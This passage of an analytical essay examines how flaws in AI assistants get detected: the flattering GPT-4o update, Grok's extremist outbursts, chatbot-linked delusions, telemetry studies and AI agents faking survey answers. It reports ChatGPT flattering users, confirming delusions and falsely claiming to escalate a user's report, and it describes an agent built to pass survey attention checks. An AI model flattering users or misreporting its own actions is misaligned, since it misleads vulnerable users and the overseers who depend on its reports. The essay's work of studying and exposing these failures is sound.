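So far, users have had limited opportunity to sort themselves this way. The Argument cites an analysis in which Grok 4 still leaned left, slightly more than Claude did, despite xAI's attempts to change Grok's politics. It suggests that a sustained effort costing a few hundred million dollars might still produce a useful model with right-wing views.

### Where competition works

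Businesses can judge a model's accuracy better than individuals can because they can check many more answers. A company that checks 1,000 answers from each of two models can usually tell a 5% error rate from an 8% one. Someone who asks each model 20 questions would expect one error from the first and one or two from the second, too small a difference to judge by. Testing can therefore make a model an experience good for a business, which can judge its quality after using it, even if it remains a credence good for an individual, who can't. A business may also be able to withdraw a large contract if the results are poor. Consumers who use the same model benefit too, but mainly on the kinds of questions that businesses test.

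Public leaderboards could do this checking for everyone if they test how models respond when users argue with them. All four of Naveed and Fain's versions scored between 53% and 54% on MMLU-Pro, where no user argues with the model. A customer who relied on that score would think the most sycophantic version was as good as the objective one, even though the sycophantic version almost always gave in under pressure. Some leaderboards instead ask users to vote between two anonymous answers, which may reward flattery. If leaderboards published a score for resisting pressure, customers could compare models on it before choosing one, and developers whose models scored badly would risk their reputations.

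It is unclear whether customers would act on such a score. Cheng and colleagues suggest in their preprint that preferences may shift once people can see sycophancy, much as people stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. Researchers could test this by repeating the choice among three chatbots and showing participants each one's score.

Competition is most likely to correct a flaw when at least one rival does better and customers soon discover the flaw or can pay someone to look for it. A coding assistant that invents commands will lose users to one that doesn't. A slant that all the leading models share puts none of them at a disadvantage, and a developer that removed it would gain little unless customers could see the improvement. Competition rewards a flaw when users enjoy it and the harm falls on someone else, as when a chatbot assures a user that she was right in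 a quarrel and her friend never gets an apology.

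## What developers, auditors and journalists have caught, and what they would miss

When customers like a flaw or can't see it, developers, auditors or journalists have to find it. They have exposed several flaws in widely used assistants since early 2025, some within hours. Most of those flaws were obvious from a single answer.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI trains an update by having the model write answers, scoring them, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The scores come from several "reward signals", which cover qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April 2025 update of GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also changed how the model handled memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when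 tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Changing how much each score counts can change which answer wins. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the two count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

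OpenAI's standard test questions, on subjects such as maths, coding and chat, showed no problem with the update. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and usage with other users'. Those who received the update liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that they were also more likely to come back every day. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

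The warning came from people who talked with the model. OpenAI says some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that there was a clearer warning, because the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test liked it. The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the A/B test results over the testers.

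The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users immediately complained about absurd praise. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

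OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when users' ratings were good. It also planned to give expert testers more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Outsiders need such announcements to know when to compare a model's old answers with its new ones.

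OpenAI withdrew the most extreme version within days, but the version it restored was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it dated from late March, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. The milder sycophancy lasted for months, because OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

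### Grok's sudden failures

Grok's faults in 2025 were even more conspicuous. For a few hours in May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", including when a baseball podcast asked it about a player's statistics (404 Media, *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*, 2025). xAI said someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May (quoted in VentureBeat, *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*).

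xAI restored the old prompt, began publishing Grok's prompts online, and promised stricter internal reviews and a monitoring team that would work around the clock. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* notes that the company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

These measures didn't prevent the "MechaHitler" episode in July. According to xAI, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code change late on 7 July reintroduced old instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. The change was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok,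 started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

By the end of that week, xAI had published the lines in Grok's instructions that it blamed. Its engineers had found them by changing the instructions in a series of experiments and checking how Grok's replies changed. Engineers can repeat this kind of test on a model as often as they like, but not on a reader, because nobody can restore her earlier beliefs before showing her a different answer.

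A similar case became public in 2026. StartupCafe's *Platforma X (Twitter) investighează postări rasiste şi ofensatoare* relays a Sky News report that X was urgently investigating racist posts Grok had produced at users' request. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report's accompanying video.

### How reports of delusions emerged

Chatbot-linked delusions took longer to notice because they developed in private conversations. In March 2025 Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. So the company had records of the disturbing conversations but did not know how common they were.

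Reporters supplied much of the early evidence. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. *Bloomberg Businessweek* interviewed 18 people who had experienced delusions or had a relative who did, and read hundreds of pages of chat logs. Its investigation, published in Spanish by El Financiero as *El lado oscuro de los chatbots de IA* (2026), describes cases involving Claude and Gemini as well as ChatGPT. But reporters can't estimate how common such crises are by collecting cases, because they hear mainly from people who recognise what happened and are willing to talk.

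OpenAI published its own estimate in October, about seven months after the emails. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, in a given week. That figure includes people who would have been ill anyway, so it doesn't show how many crises ChatGPT caused or worsened. The estimate also came from conversations after GPT-5's release, so it can't show how much worse the problem had been in the spring.

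Tracing the cause was also difficult because OpenAI had made several changes close together. The sycophantic version came out in March, an upgrade on 10 April let ChatGPT draw on a user's entire chat history, and the more flattering update followed two weeks later. Futurism's *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?* describes two men who compared their experiences and realised that their wives' spiritual delusions had begun around the time of the memory upgrade. Two matching dates are weak evidence, though OpenAI says that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. The company could compare people who had used the new memory feature with people who hadn't, but outsiders didn't have the records they needed.

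Events eventually disproved some of these beliefs, but they rarely test a latent slant in this way. Micky Small, a screenwriter in Los Angeles, went to a beach to meet a soulmate ChatGPT had promised would be there, but nobody came. CBS News' *These people turned to ChatGPT for information* reports that she later joined one of two support groups, for affected users and for their friends and relatives, which together have over 300 members.

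Even a user who recognises the problem may not reach anyone who can fix it. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of chats between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a Canadian who spent nearly a month believing that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks told ChatGPT to report the episode to OpenAI, it falsely claimed to be escalating the conversation for review. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, also found that the company's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so the tools could detect the problem, but they help only if someone acts on their alerts.

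### A slow change that somebody could count

Developers have caught at least one fault that grew gradually. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked for "goblin" to be included in the check. Use of the word had risen by 175%, but OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming.

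The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4 in early 2026. OpenAI then found that a personality setting called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On those figures, mentions of goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. One of the reward signals for that personality tended to score answers with creature words higher, and the habit had spread to answers without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI retired the setting and removed the signal. But GPT-5.5 had already started training and had the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress it there.

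This case supports the optimists, because a developer detected a harmless lean and traced it to its source. But the lean was easier to find because it showed up in a searchable word, "goblin". No single word would reveal that an account of the Seattle strike gives too little space to its opponents. OpenAI could also compare responses that used the Nerdy setting with the 97.5% that didn't. A slant that affected every setting equally would not have stood out in that comparison.

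Known faults are a biased sample of all faults, because people mostly catch abrupt or vivid ones. Suppose assistants have 100 faults, 10 abrupt and 90 gradual, and investigators catch 90% of the abrupt ones and 10% of the gradual ones. They will find nine of each, so half the known faults will be abrupt, even though only a tenth of all faults are. The other 81 gradual faults will remain undiscovered. Quick repairs in famous cases therefore reveal little about how long a typical fault lasts. But the absence of known cases doesn't show that many slight slants exist.

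### What telemetry shows

Telemetry can find faults that no user reports. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Software grouped similar cases and summarised them, so researchers could study patterns without reading people's chats.

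About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. In these conversations, Claude might confirm a delusion or invent information. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases among them. Moderate or severe potential for any of the distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

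These figures measure risk, not changed beliefs. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a user had adopted a false belief and perhaps acted on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They consider this a lower bound, since people can act on bad advice without returning to tell the chatbot. But classifier errors could make the estimates too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, false alarms alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one.

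To study changes over time, the team used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe cases became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A shift in topics can't fully explain the increase, because it also occurred within the riskiest subjects. Anthropic had released new models in May, but the rise continued gradually over several months. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may have given users fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, so troubling conversations made up a larger share of those they rated.

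User ratings would have been a poor way to detect these problems. Users gave a thumbs up to potentially distorting conversations more often than to conversations in general, even when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average when people regretted a message that Claude had written for them. A developer that watched only for dissatisfied users would notice some bad advice about what to do, but could miss conversations that left users satisfied and misinformed.

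This study's method would probably miss a latent slant. The screening model might discard an ordinary question about 1919 as irrelevant. If it didn't, the rating model might still put a slanted summary in its lowest category, which covers answers that are accurate and suitably humble. The moderate category includes biased information, but the rating model would have to detect the bias, and a Claude model rating another Claude model may have the same standard of fairness.

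Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether a user's views shifted over months. Even a complete chat history would rarely show what the user believed before or after the conversations, so researchers would have to ask.

### How many people a study would need

To detect a shift in belief, researchers could compare people who used a slanted assistant with people who didn't. If *d* is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations and each group has *n* people, chance typically moves the measured difference by about √(2/*n*), its standard error. For an 80% chance of finding the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). Solving *d* = 2.8√(2/*n*) for *n* gives:

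*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations requires about 1,570 people in each group. Detecting a shift of 0.02, one-fifth as large, requires 25 times as many, or about 39,000 in each group.

These numbers hold only if the groups are alike except for their use of the assistant. If its users were already 0.05 standard deviations more sympathetic to strikes, that gap would be larger than the effect the researchers were looking for, and surveying more people would not remove it. Random assignment removes this problem, but people in the comparison group can still pick up the slant from search summaries, colleagues or another assistant.

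If the comparison group receives a fraction *c* of the shift through these routes, the difference between the groups falls to (1 − *c*)*d*, and detecting it requires a larger sample.

| True shift | Comparison group unaffected | Comparison group gets half the shift | Comparison group gets 90% of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 per group | 6,280 per group | 157,000 per group |
| 0.02 SD | 39,000 per group | 157,000 per group | 3.9 million per group |

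If both groups in a study had undergone the whole shift in belief, the study would find no difference between them, however large the sample or well run the study. Comparing ChatGPT users with Gemini users wouldn't help if both assistants leaned the same way, and neither would an A/B test between two versions of ChatGPT with the same slant.

Researchers could instead compare beliefs before and after people adopted AI. This requires no unexposed group, but it does require a baseline, and AI may have contaminated the later surveys. Researchers also couldn't tell from a change in average opinion alone whether assistants, inflation or a recent teachers' strike caused it.

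Developers have a better opportunity to detect effects on belief when they release an update, because for a while some users have the new version and others don't. But OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o measured whether people liked it and came back, and the company then moved everyone to the new version in about a day. If it had kept the two groups separate for a few months and surveyed their beliefs, it might have learned whether flattery changed what people thought.

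### Audits and the search for a neutral reference

An auditor tests the model's answers rather than people's beliefs, so she doesn't need a population unexposed to AI. Collecting 39,000 answers also costs far less than surveying 39,000 people, so she can measure a slight slant precisely.

The type of test an auditor uses affects which slants she finds. She might ask models whether they agree with a list of political statements, which makes them easy to compare. But a model that refuses to take sides on labour law may still write a lopsided history of a strike. Asking for the best argument on each side can reveal that a model argues one side better, but someone who asks what happened during the strike wants neither argument. The most relevant test is to ask ordinary questions and have readers with varied politics judge what the answers include and leave out.

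In October 2025 OpenAI published a political bias test of about 500 questions and also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual responses showed any sign of political bias. That is reassuring about blatant partisanship, but most ChatGPT conversations aren't about politics, so the percentage would be small however biased the political answers were. Checking individual answers for visible bias can also miss a lean that is too slight to notice in any one answer and appears only in the average.

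An auditor needs a neutral reference to call that average slanted, and the choice of reference can change the result considerably. In the experiment by Shu and colleagues, the default GPT-4o text left readers 0.10 points more liberal on a five-point scale than Wikipedia did. An auditor could instead compare the default text with the midpoint between the reader averages for the deliberately liberal and conservative versions, which was 3.515. The default text's average was 3.57, about 0.055 points above that midpoint, so this reference reduces the measured slant by almost half.

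Other references also have problems. Giving each side equal space would treat a baseless claim about vaccines as equal to a well-supported one. The average voter's opinion differs between countries and can be wrong. Expert consensus can settle many factual questions, but not how much sympathy strikers deserve. An auditor can at least publish results measured against several references, so that readers can see which findings depend on the choice of reference.

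An auditor can avoid choosing a political centre by comparing how a model treats similar events on opposite sides. For example, she could check whether it devotes as much of its account to the grievances of anti-union protesters as to those of strikers. She would still have to decide which events were similar enough to compare. She could also test successive versions of the same model without choosing a centre. That would show whether the slant had changed, but not whether the first version was fair.

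### What outsiders can legally see

Anyone can question a public chatbot, but outsiders need the company's records to learn what it tells real users. In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request unpublished data from very large online platforms and search engines. The research must concern systemic risks, including harm to public debate and elections. A national regulator vets each request, and a company can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

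This right applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They include X, where Grok posts its replies, and Google Search, which shows AI summaries. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function in 2025, which is above the threshold. But designating that function as a search engine wouldn't necessarily give researchers access to conversations in which ChatGPT answers without searching. Enforcement can also be slow. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, more than two years after X's obligations under the law began, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to public data.

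The EU's AI Act gives the Commission more power over the models themselves, but gives independent researchers no general right to inspect them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that don't. It can also demand information, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it. The Act defines serious incidents by outcomes such as death, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot could qualify, but a small shift in millions of people's views of strikes almost certainly wouldn't.

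Neither law can make a company hand over a record of users' beliefs that it never collected. Researchers could build one with volunteers who donate their chats and answer the same questions about their beliefs every few months. They could then compare what an assistant told each person with how her views changed. EU data protection law entitles people to a copy of their personal data, and several assistants let users download their chats. But volunteers may be unusually interested in AI or unusually wary of it, and detecting a shift of 0.02 standard deviations would still take tens of thousands of them.

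## Whether surveys, science, journalism and public agencies are losing the ability to detect harm

Tens of thousands of volunteers can help detect a slant only if they answer for themselves. Researchers usually recruit groups this large online, and participants can now have AI answer for them. Scientists, reporters and officials also work with AI or compete with it, so the pessimists expect similar problems at every step of the correction chain. The measured damage varies a lot between institutions, and some of the worst declines began years before ChatGPT.

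### Fake respondents in surveys

Surveys provide the baseline for noticing a change in belief, the first step in the chain. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent to test how easily a machine could corrupt survey answers. He gave it an invented person's age, sex, schooling, income, state and party, and a memory of its earlier answers. The full version pauses as if reading and types one letter at a time, with typos.

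Survey companies screen out careless people and crude bots with attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer. Westwood gave the agent 20 of these checks 300 times each, having it pose as a new invented person each time, and it made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts. It also declined 97.7% of the time when a question called for something few people can do, such as writing code in the programming language FORTRAN.

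A few fake respondents can reverse the result of a close poll. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, averaging 1,599 respondents each, and calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead. For instance, a two-point lead in a poll of 1,600 people is a lead of 32 supporters, so adding 33 fake supporters of the other candidate would put that candidate ahead.

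Bots could also produce a shift like one a slanted assistant might cause. If opinion is evenly split and a fraction *f* of the sample are bots that all choose one side, that side's share rises to 50% + *f*/2. In a sample with 1.6% bots, the share would rise by 0.8 points, the same as if opinion had really shifted by 0.02 standard deviations.

AI agents that answer surveys might favour one party even when nobody tells them to. When Westwood gave his agents no instruction to favour a party, they preferred an unnamed Democrat for president in 2028 to an unnamed Republican by 56% to 38%. He had no matching sample of people, so the gap may partly reflect the backgrounds of the invented characters the agents played. Anyone using agents to fake survey responses is most likely to be doing it for money, since it costs about five cents to have an agent complete a survey that pays $1.50.

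Westwood doesn't claim that such agents already dominate online surveys. To save time, he had the model answer his questions directly instead of through a survey website, which skips some of the obstacles a fraudster would face. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that filling in one survey is much easier than going undetected for months in the panel of a company that checks devices, identities and patterns of behaviour. *PNAS*, the journal that published Westwood's study, rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, which supplies research participants, and another used to advise it.

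Estimates of how many survey answers are written by AI vary widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, the most reassuring study, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and found likely agents almost only on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. Even those looked more like scripted bots than language models.

Prolific funded that study and built its detector, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The detector made no mistakes in a trial on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. But a detector that misses about 2% of agents could still catch all 125, and the trial used only five AI systems. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't check the detector because Prolific hasn't released it.

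*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* is more worrying. It found that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests designed to catch AI agents, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* recorded keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 to look for answers they couldn't have typed. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, looked for AI-written text in a November 2024 survey of 11,114 Americans.

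| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Respondents that an automated detector flagged as agents | 11–16% on MTurk, 1% or less elsewhere |
| *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* | Participants who failed tests for AI agents | 6–41%, depending on the platform |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Participants who submitted text they probably hadn't typed | About 9% |
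| Mercer | Written answers that were probably AI | 1% |

These figures measure different things. Someone who pastes a paragraph from ChatGPT is still a person, and the age and vote she reports may be accurate. A bored human can also fail a test meant to detect machines. The keystroke study estimates that undetected cheating at the level it found could shrink measured effects by 10% and increase the required sample by up to 30%. At that upper limit, a study that needed 39,000 people in each group would need about 51,000, which would be more expensive but still feasible.

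Human respondents remain the larger problem. In Mercer's survey, 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% claimed at least one of four things that were almost certainly untrue. Removing that 18% cut the share who answered "yes" to nearly everything from 7% to 1%. Keeping only respondents who matched voter records raised that share to 12%, because this mostly discarded honest people who didn't want to give their names. Westwood's agent would probably pass trap questions like the one about the space station, since it never claimed to have visited the moon.

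Researchers have also corrected some false alarms. One team reported signs that bots had entered its Prolific data, then conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that a critic had shown these signs were insufficient evidence of bots. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an earlier investigation in which apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the money.

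Pollsters can avoid most of this fraud by choosing participants themselves, as Pew Research Center does by writing to people at randomly selected home addresses. In Pew's *Q&A* on bogus respondents, Courtney Kennedy, who oversees its methods, estimates that a fraudster with five bot accounts could earn $30,000 a month from polls that anyone can join, compared with about $22 for a member of Pew's panel who had AI answer everything. Westwood agrees that samples drawn from addresses are probably immune.

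The main weakness of surveys, low response rates, predates ChatGPT. The response rate to Pew's telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 3% for a 2026 online survey, a figure that also counts people who declined to join the panel or later left it. That survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points. The margin for a comparison between two surveys of that size is about 2.5 points, so a shift of 0.8 points would be too small to detect even if every respondent were human and answered honestly.

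### Polls without people

Some companies now run polls without human respondents. They ask a language model to answer as, for example, a white graduate in Utah who earns $70,000, and repeat this for thousands of invented people. *AI polls are fake polls*, an article on Nate Silver's website, reports that Axios published a finding about whether "people" trust their doctors without mentioning that the answers came from language models. Another pollster added 114 AI agents to 373 real respondents, so nearly a quarter of its sample was AI.

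Simulated respondents can sometimes reproduce the headline results of real polls. But Silver points out that they would miss a shift in opinion within a group that nobody had interviewed. A poll simulated by a model trained on last year's answers can't show that an assistant has since changed people's minds. If the same model wrote slanted summaries and simulated the public, its slant could even appear in the poll as public opinion.

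*Public Opinion in the Age of AI*, a July 2026 preprint that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, argues that AI can blur the line between measuring opinion and manufacturing it. "Public opinion" has always meant both the beliefs people hold and the answers they give when asked. These differ in any poll because wording and context affect the answers, but real respondents can still give answers the pollster did not expect. The preprint warns of "epistemic collapse" if AI-generated responses replace human ones, since research would then lose its connection to the people it is meant to describe. Published simulations could also influence real opinion if readers mistook them for their neighbours' views.

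This is still mostly a risk. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) describe synthetic respondents as relatively uncommon, while AI is already widely used to transcribe interviews and sort written answers. They want every survey that uses AI to disclose which tasks the AI did, how many respondents were human, and how people checked the results. Under that rule, readers would have known that the doctors poll had no human respondents.

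### Papers and peer review

Scientists can trace a change in belief to its cause, as Shu and colleagues did with the history summaries. Other scientists then have to read the work, look for mistakes and decide whether to believe it. Scientists have quickly come to use AI both to write papers and to read them.

*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) cites an estimate that authors used AI for at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) reports that by the end of December 2025, almost 90% of papers in PMC, a free archive of biomedical research, showed signs of AI-assisted writing or editing. The increase is probably real but smaller than these figures suggest, since the first is a minimum for abstracts and the second covers whole papers. A paper can also show signs of AI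 because its author was writing in a second language and used a chatbot to tidy the grammar.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million preprints. Scientists who began using language models to draft manuscripts then produced 23.7% to 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. If a field's output rose by half and its reviewers spent the same total time reviewing, each paper would get a third less attention on average.

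Kusumegi and colleagues also found that writing style had become a worse guide to the quality of research, which they judged by whether a manuscript was later published. More complex writing used to go with a higher chance of publication, but among manuscripts written with AI it went with a lower one. Editors who relied on style will have to read more closely or find another shortcut, such as the author's reputation. Relying on reputation would hinder correction, because the historian who finds the slant might work at a little-known university.

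But AI-assisted papers aren't necessarily worse. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examined 69,209 health informatics articles and found that the AI-assisted ones had similar visibility and impact to the others and drew on a wider range of earlier work. The AI-assisted articles also covered a narrower range of topics, which fits the worry that shared tools narrow research. The comparison relied on software to identify AI-assisted papers, and it can't separate the effect of AI from differences between the scientists who use it and those who don't.

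A loss of independent judgement would do the most harm in peer review. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, received 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers for its 2026 meeting. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) uses labels from a detector that classed 15,899 of those reviews, or 21%, as AI-generated. If these had been distributed at random among papers with four reviews each, about 61% of papers would have had at least one, and about 20% two or more.

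A second AI review may add little to the first. In the same paper, AI reviewers assessed 60 ICLR submissions, and their reviews varied less than human ones. Disagreement between reviewers is useful because it helps an editor see where to look.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that reviews written with AI help matched conferences' final decisions less well than human reviews did, even for borderline papers, where advice matters most. Reviews written entirely by AI were poor at separating strong papers from weak ones. However, final decisions can be wrong, so a reviewer who disagrees with one may be right.

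None of these studies counts how many errors reviewers catch, so they show that science is under strain but not that it has become worse at finding mistakes. It wasn't very good at finding them before, either. In a project published in 2015, psychologists tried to replicate 97 published findings and succeeded with only 36% of them. In 2023 the publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 papers, many of which it had accepted before ChatGPT existed.

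Conferences are experimenting with ways to adapt. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence has piloted AI reviews that authors receive alongside human ones, while people still make the decisions. ICML, a machine-learning conference, adopted a policy on AI use by reviewers in 2026. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports a randomised experiment there on its effects. Such an experiment is an unusually direct way for an institution to learn whether a tool is damaging it.

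### News organisations

Journalists can pressure developers to act, and they can also find faults themselves, as the *New York Times* did with chatbot-linked mental health crises. That work takes reporters months and requires funding.

AI answers threaten news organizations' income because readers can get the news without visiting the site that reported it. Using data from Chartbeat, a company that measures web traffic, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism reported in January 2026 that Google searches had sent a third fewer visitors to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier. AI summaries probably account for some of the decline, but Google also changes its results in other ways, and news events differ from year to year.

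Lost revenue is harder to establish. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, said in a 2025 lawsuit against Google that its income from affiliate links had fallen by more than a third from its peak, and it blamed lost search traffic. Penske has a reason to stress its losses because it is suing for damages. Some publishers now earn money from AI companies. Amazon agreed to pay the *New York Times* a reported $20 million to $25 million a year to use its work, about 1% of the newspaper's revenue. Small local papers have much less bargaining power.

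American newspapers had already cut their newsroom staff from about 71,000 in 2008 to about 31,000 in 2020, mostly because advertising had moved to the internet. AI may now be reducing the income of newspapers that have little left to cut.

How much newsroom cuts weaken correction depends on which newsrooms shrink. A slant in ChatGPT is the same in Seattle as in Sydney, so one well-funded newspaper anywhere could expose it. But if Seattle's reporters have gone, nobody in Sydney will report what a Seattle strike was about. Assistants will then have fewer reliable reports to summarise, and readers will have fewer to check the summaries against.

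AI assistants also misrepresent the journalism that remains. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. About 31% had serious problems with sources, such as missing or wrong attributions, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. The answers date from mid-2025, and newer models may do better. The journalists also knew they were judging products that compete with their employers, which may have biased their ratings.

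A reader who sees a false claim wrongly attributed to the BBC is misinformed, and may also trust the BBC less when it later reports something true. The evidence so far shows that news outlets have lost traffic and could plausibly lose revenue, but it doesn't show how many investigations newspapers have dropped as a result.

### Public agencies

Governments supply baseline statistics and can require that problems be fixed. The clearest recent failure in official statistics was unrelated to AI. In October 2023 Britain's Office for National Statistics suspended its usual employment estimates because too few people were answering its Labour Force Survey. Fewer than one in five households approached took part, down from nearly half ten years earlier. An agency with so few responses would struggle to detect a small change of any kind.

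AI adds a risk that officials will rely on work nobody has checked. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of its A$440,000 fee for a report, after an academic noticed that the report cited publications that didn't exist. Deloitte had used a language model for some of the work. One reader with the right knowledge exposed the errors and the government published a revised report, but a one-sided selection of real references would have been much harder to spot.

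Beyond such cases and the fear of overloaded comment systems, there is little data on how AI affects agencies' ability to find problems. For most public agencies, the loss of this ability is therefore possible but undocumented.

### Whether people can still judge without AI

All of these institutions depend on people who can notice problems that machines miss. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* tested how 10 to 15 minutes of AI help affects that ability. In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

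People who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The AI users also skipped more of the problems, 20% compared with 11%. But part of the gap arose because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, which left more people who were weak at maths in the AI group.

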